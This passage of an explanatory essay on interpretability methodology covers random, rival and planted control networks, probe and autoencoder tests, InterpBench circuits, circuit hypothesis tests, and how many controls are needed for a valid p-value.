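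Networks that use a rival algorithm are also the hardest controls to obtain. A researcher can choose an architecture or a task that makes the claimed algorithm impossible, or she can build the rival algorithm into a network directly. Either way, she needs evidence that the network uses the rival algorithm, and that evidence can't come from the metric she is testing, because she would then be using the metric to choose its own controls.

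Shuffling labels before training produces a network that has memorised arbitrary answers. Shuffling them only when fitting a probe tests the fitting procedure, much as using an algorithm with random predictions tests an alignment map.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists further controls that need no training. One replaces the weights of a single block with random ones. Another applies a random rotation to the activations at one layer, which preserves the distances between them but mixes the neurons. If a score stays the same after the rotation, it does not depend on individual neurons.

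The natural matched control for a circuit is a random part of the network with the same number of connections. *MechRL* (2026) uses this control because its search rewards an agent for finding circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour, so a high score could be an artefact of the reward. If a random circuit of the same size reproduced the behaviour equally well, the choice of connections would not matter.

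### Probes on trained and random networks

*Dead Salmons* also turns the comparison with random networks into a formal test. The researcher applies her whole method to the network under study, which gives a score T, and then to B control networks. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of control networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

The team tried this with three kinds of probe and 100 random networks for each:

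| What the probe predicts | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | every layer better | no layer distinguishable |
| Parts of speech | BERT | every layer better | only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia, 160 million weights | clearly better, even at the embeddings | better by the final layers |

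The test can evidently come out either way. The sentiment probes had looked successful at every layer, with large effects relative to guessing, but probes on random networks did about as well. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Its advantage over random networks grew in the later layers, and the probes used only 1,000 sentences, so a larger test might have detected a difference.

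The location experiment used a stricter control, which kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. A researcher who compared the trained model's last layer only with guessing would have attributed information to the layers that was mostly in the embeddings already.

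### Autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to look for the concepts a language model represents. They show a second language model text that activates a latent, ask it to describe the pattern, and score the description by how well it predicts where the latent is active.

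Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on several random versions of them. One version was the model before any training. Others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and either kept or replaced the trained embeddings. In the largest model, the description scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest, the random versions scored lower, which fits an earlier finding that these scores could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers.

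On several measures, networks with randomly redrawn weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model at initialisation did, probably because their weights were closer in size to the trained ones. An untrained network may therefore score low for reasons unrelated to algorithms, such as the size of its weights, and using redrawn weights removes that reason.

In another control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, so no word had a consistent representation. Description scores dropped almost to chance. This shows that the metric can come out negative, but the control was too easy. Anyone who used only this control would have concluded that the metric detects learned concepts.

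The entropy of a latent's activity over tokens did distinguish trained from random networks. This entropy is low if the latent responds to a single word and high if it responds to many. It rose through the layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, whose latents mostly tracked individual words. However, entropy was also high throughout the noise control, so high entropy is evidence of an abstract concept only if the latent also has a good description. Heap and colleagues call their analysis preliminary.

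### Keeping the procedure and removing the content

Random networks are less useful for testing a claim about one step inside a trained model, because they usually can't perform the behaviour being studied. *What Would Falsify It?* therefore uses controls within the same model. Arshia Eftekharizadeh tested whether a language model, when explaining an answer, draws on whatever caused that answer. Each multiple-choice question began with a cue, a sentence in which an expert recommended a wrong option. The cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but their explanations seldom mentioned the cue.

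The study collected three kinds of evidence that the cue influences the explanation, and gave each its own control:

| Evidence | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the cue's effect | Random components of the same kind in the same layers | The top components carried 1.85 times as much, but the rule required 2 |
| Copying activations from the answer shifts the explanation | Activations copied from a run with a different cue | Shifts of 0.194 and 0.189, almost the same |
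| Erasing a direction that encodes the cue shifts the explanation | A random direction, and a direction fitted to shuffled cue labels | The shuffled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the largest effect |

The largest effect came from Llama-3.2-3B. A direction in its activations predicted the cue with an R² of about 0.95, and erasing it shifted the explanation more than erasing a random direction with a similar spread. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels had most of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the scrambled direction must reproduce clearly less than half of the effect, so the result failed the test. With only the random-direction control, it would have looked like a success.

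Two directions of equal length can change the activations by different amounts, so the study also measured the size of each edit. In the comparison above, the edits were similar in size. In a fourth model, one intervention met every condition, but the edits along the cue direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and 12 times as large as those along the random one, so the larger effect may have come from the larger edits. Eftekharizadeh reported both the pass and the difference in edit size, and did not change the rule afterwards.

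The fourth model also shows why the last step of the procedure needs new data. On the data used to settle the design, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with a confidence interval above zero. On the test data, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

Failing one of these controls means only that the claim is not established for that intervention, at that place and strength. The model might still use the cue through an untested pathway. To argue that it doesn't, a researcher would need to show that the same method finds a pathway of the expected size when one exists.

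### Compiled and planted circuits

Positive controls are difficult because nobody knows for certain which algorithm an ordinary trained network runs. A researcher can force a network to use a known algorithm, but that network may no longer resemble the ones she wants to study.

Tracr, by David Lindner and colleagues, compiles a short program, such as one that reverses a sequence, directly into the weights of a transformer, without training. The algorithm is known exactly, but the network looks very unlike a trained one. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most of its weights and activations are zero and that no two features share neurons. A metric may succeed on such a network because there is so little else to find. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own experiments with planted mechanisms, which assume that the mechanism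 is sparse and that the researcher's list of candidate terms includes the right ones.

InterpBench is a compromise. Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits, 85 of them from Tracr programs. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the network in two situations:

- A swap inside the planned circuit did not change the output as the algorithm predicts.
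- A swap outside the circuit changed the output at all.

The second penalty was necessary because without it, networks could pass every swap test inside the circuit while other parts also influenced the answer. Networks trained with the penalty had weights much more like those of ordinary trained networks than Tracr's are, and a circuit-finding program's behavior on them was also closer to its behavior on ordinary networks.

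The planted circuits are still an imperfect test. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuits affected the output. The circuits may be incomplete, or zeroing may be an unreliable intervention, as many researchers believe. The gradients in these networks were also unusually small, which may have put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not give faithful results on large language models. That inference is usually reasonable, but it is weaker when the way they planted the circuit could have caused the failure. Success is even weaker evidence about large language models, because each network is tiny and performs a single task.

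When a circuit is known, researchers can also count missed connections and false connections separately. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) did this for three methods on 16 InterpBench networks. Missed connections made up 72% to 81% of the errors. One method missed more connections per network than its closest competitor (1.90 versus 1.65) but added fewer false ones (0.44 versus 0.54). A single combined score would not show this trade-off, which matters if false connections are the greater danger.

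### Testing the tests on known circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used compiled networks to check a set of tests before applying them to circuits that other researchers had found. They began with three demanding tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone should outperform the full model on individual examples about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
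- Independence: after removing the circuit, the rest of the network's performance should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers had added to it.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled with Tracr | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
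| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect objects | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years | fail | fail | fail |

The induction and Python circuits come from toy transformers. In GPT-2, the indirect-object circuit picks the right name to complete a sentence, and the later-years circuit completes a range such as "from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

The compiled circuits show that a circuit can pass the tests, and the other circuits show that one can fail. However, a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data reveal a problem, so using too few examples would make a faulty circuit more likely to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

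The more lenient tests compare a circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, the circuit must be more faithful to the model than at least 90% of random circuits, at a significance level of 0.05. By the binomial formula, this means beating at least 96 of the 100. All four discovered circuits beat random circuits of some larger sizes, and the indirect-object and later-years circuits beat even those with 90% of the model's connections.

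These circuits are far from random, even though they fail the strict tests. They also contain connections that they don't need. Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the later-years circuit with little effect on faithfulness. If published circuits are used as the correct answers when testing a new method, a method that rightly leaves out those connections will score lower.

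The type of ablation can also change the result. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and tested whether the more faithful one also behaved better on held-out examples. In one group of candidates, the more faithful circuit behaved worse in 24.4% of pairs when the researchers replaced ablated activations with ones from other inputs, and in 46.2% when they used averages. Researchers therefore have to use the same type of ablation for the controls as for the network under study.

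### How many control networks

With B control networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which occurs when the network under study scores higher than all of them. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires at least 19 controls, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

A p-value for one network is not the same as the metric's false positive rate. To estimate that rate, the researcher fixes a threshold and counts how many controls pass. If none do, the rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/B), with 95% confidence:

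| Control networks, none of which pass | Smallest p-value | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.17 | 45% |
| 19 | 0.05 | 15% |
| 59 | 0.017 | 5% |
| 99 | 0.01 | 3% |
| 299 | 0.003 | 1% |

These bounds apply only to the type of control that she used, so a bound from untrained networks does not cover rivals.

Testing many parts of a network raises the number of controls needed. If a researcher tests 12 layers separately and corrects for this by dividing 0.05 by 12, she needs 239 controls before any layer can pass. If she instead compares only the highest score in each network, as with attention heads, she needs only 19.

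To test a claim about a training method rather than one network, a researcher has to compare groups of networks. Suppose three trained networks all score higher than three untrained ones. There are 20 ways to choose three networks out of six, so this would happen by chance one time in 20, and the one-sided p-value cannot go below 0.05. With four networks in each group, the lowest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014, and with five it is 1/252, or about 0.004.

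None of these p-values depends on the size of the difference. A network that beats 19 controls by 0.001 gets the same 0.05 as one that beats them by 0.5. The researcher should also report the difference between the scores, in units that are meaningful for the claim. *What Would Falsify It?* measures each effect as a fraction of the effect of actually changing the cue. In one model with 8 billion weights, replacing the cue information had an effect that was statistically distinguishable from zero but was about 0.01% of the effect of changing the cue.

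### Cost and the structure of random networks

For many metrics, these tests don't take much computing. An untrained network needs no training, and *Dead Salmons* notes that rotating activations or randomising one block takes no more than a single run of the model. Scoring the attention heads of 19 untrained copies takes little computing compared with training the original.

The objection is stronger when the analysis takes a lot of compute. Heap and colleagues trained each autoencoder on 100 million tokens, and repeating that for 19 random networks would multiply the compute by 20. A researcher can reduce this by testing one layer, or by running the full set of controls on a smaller model and only a few on the large one. Training a rival to a large language model will usually be impractical. Without one, she can still claim that the model learned a pattern and uses it, but she will need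 a different kind of evidence to claim that it runs this algorithm and no other.

Exploratory work doesn't need the full procedure. *Dead Salmons* exempts research that aims to generate hypotheses, and someone looking through a network for ideas can reasonably postpone the controls until she has a claim to test.

Another objection is that a high score on a random network may be correct, because the network may contain real structure. Text is already sparse, since most words and topics are absent from any given passage, and Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may preserve that sparseness. In small experiments, they found signs that random layers can also add to it. An autoencoder trained on a random transformer may therefore describe its activations correctly. The part-of-speech probes are similar, because much of the information they detect is already in the words and survives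 random layers.

A random network that contains the pattern is a true positive if the claim is only that the pattern is present, but a false positive if the claim is that the model learned it. The evidence for learning is how much higher the trained network scores than the random one.

Random weights can also be part of a working algorithm. Heap and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhong and Andreas, who trained only the embeddings of a transformer, left the other weights random, and found that it could learn algorithmic tasks. Like the random networks that computed XOR, such a network may contain the algorithm. A researcher should therefore check whether a control can do the task before counting its high score as a false positive.
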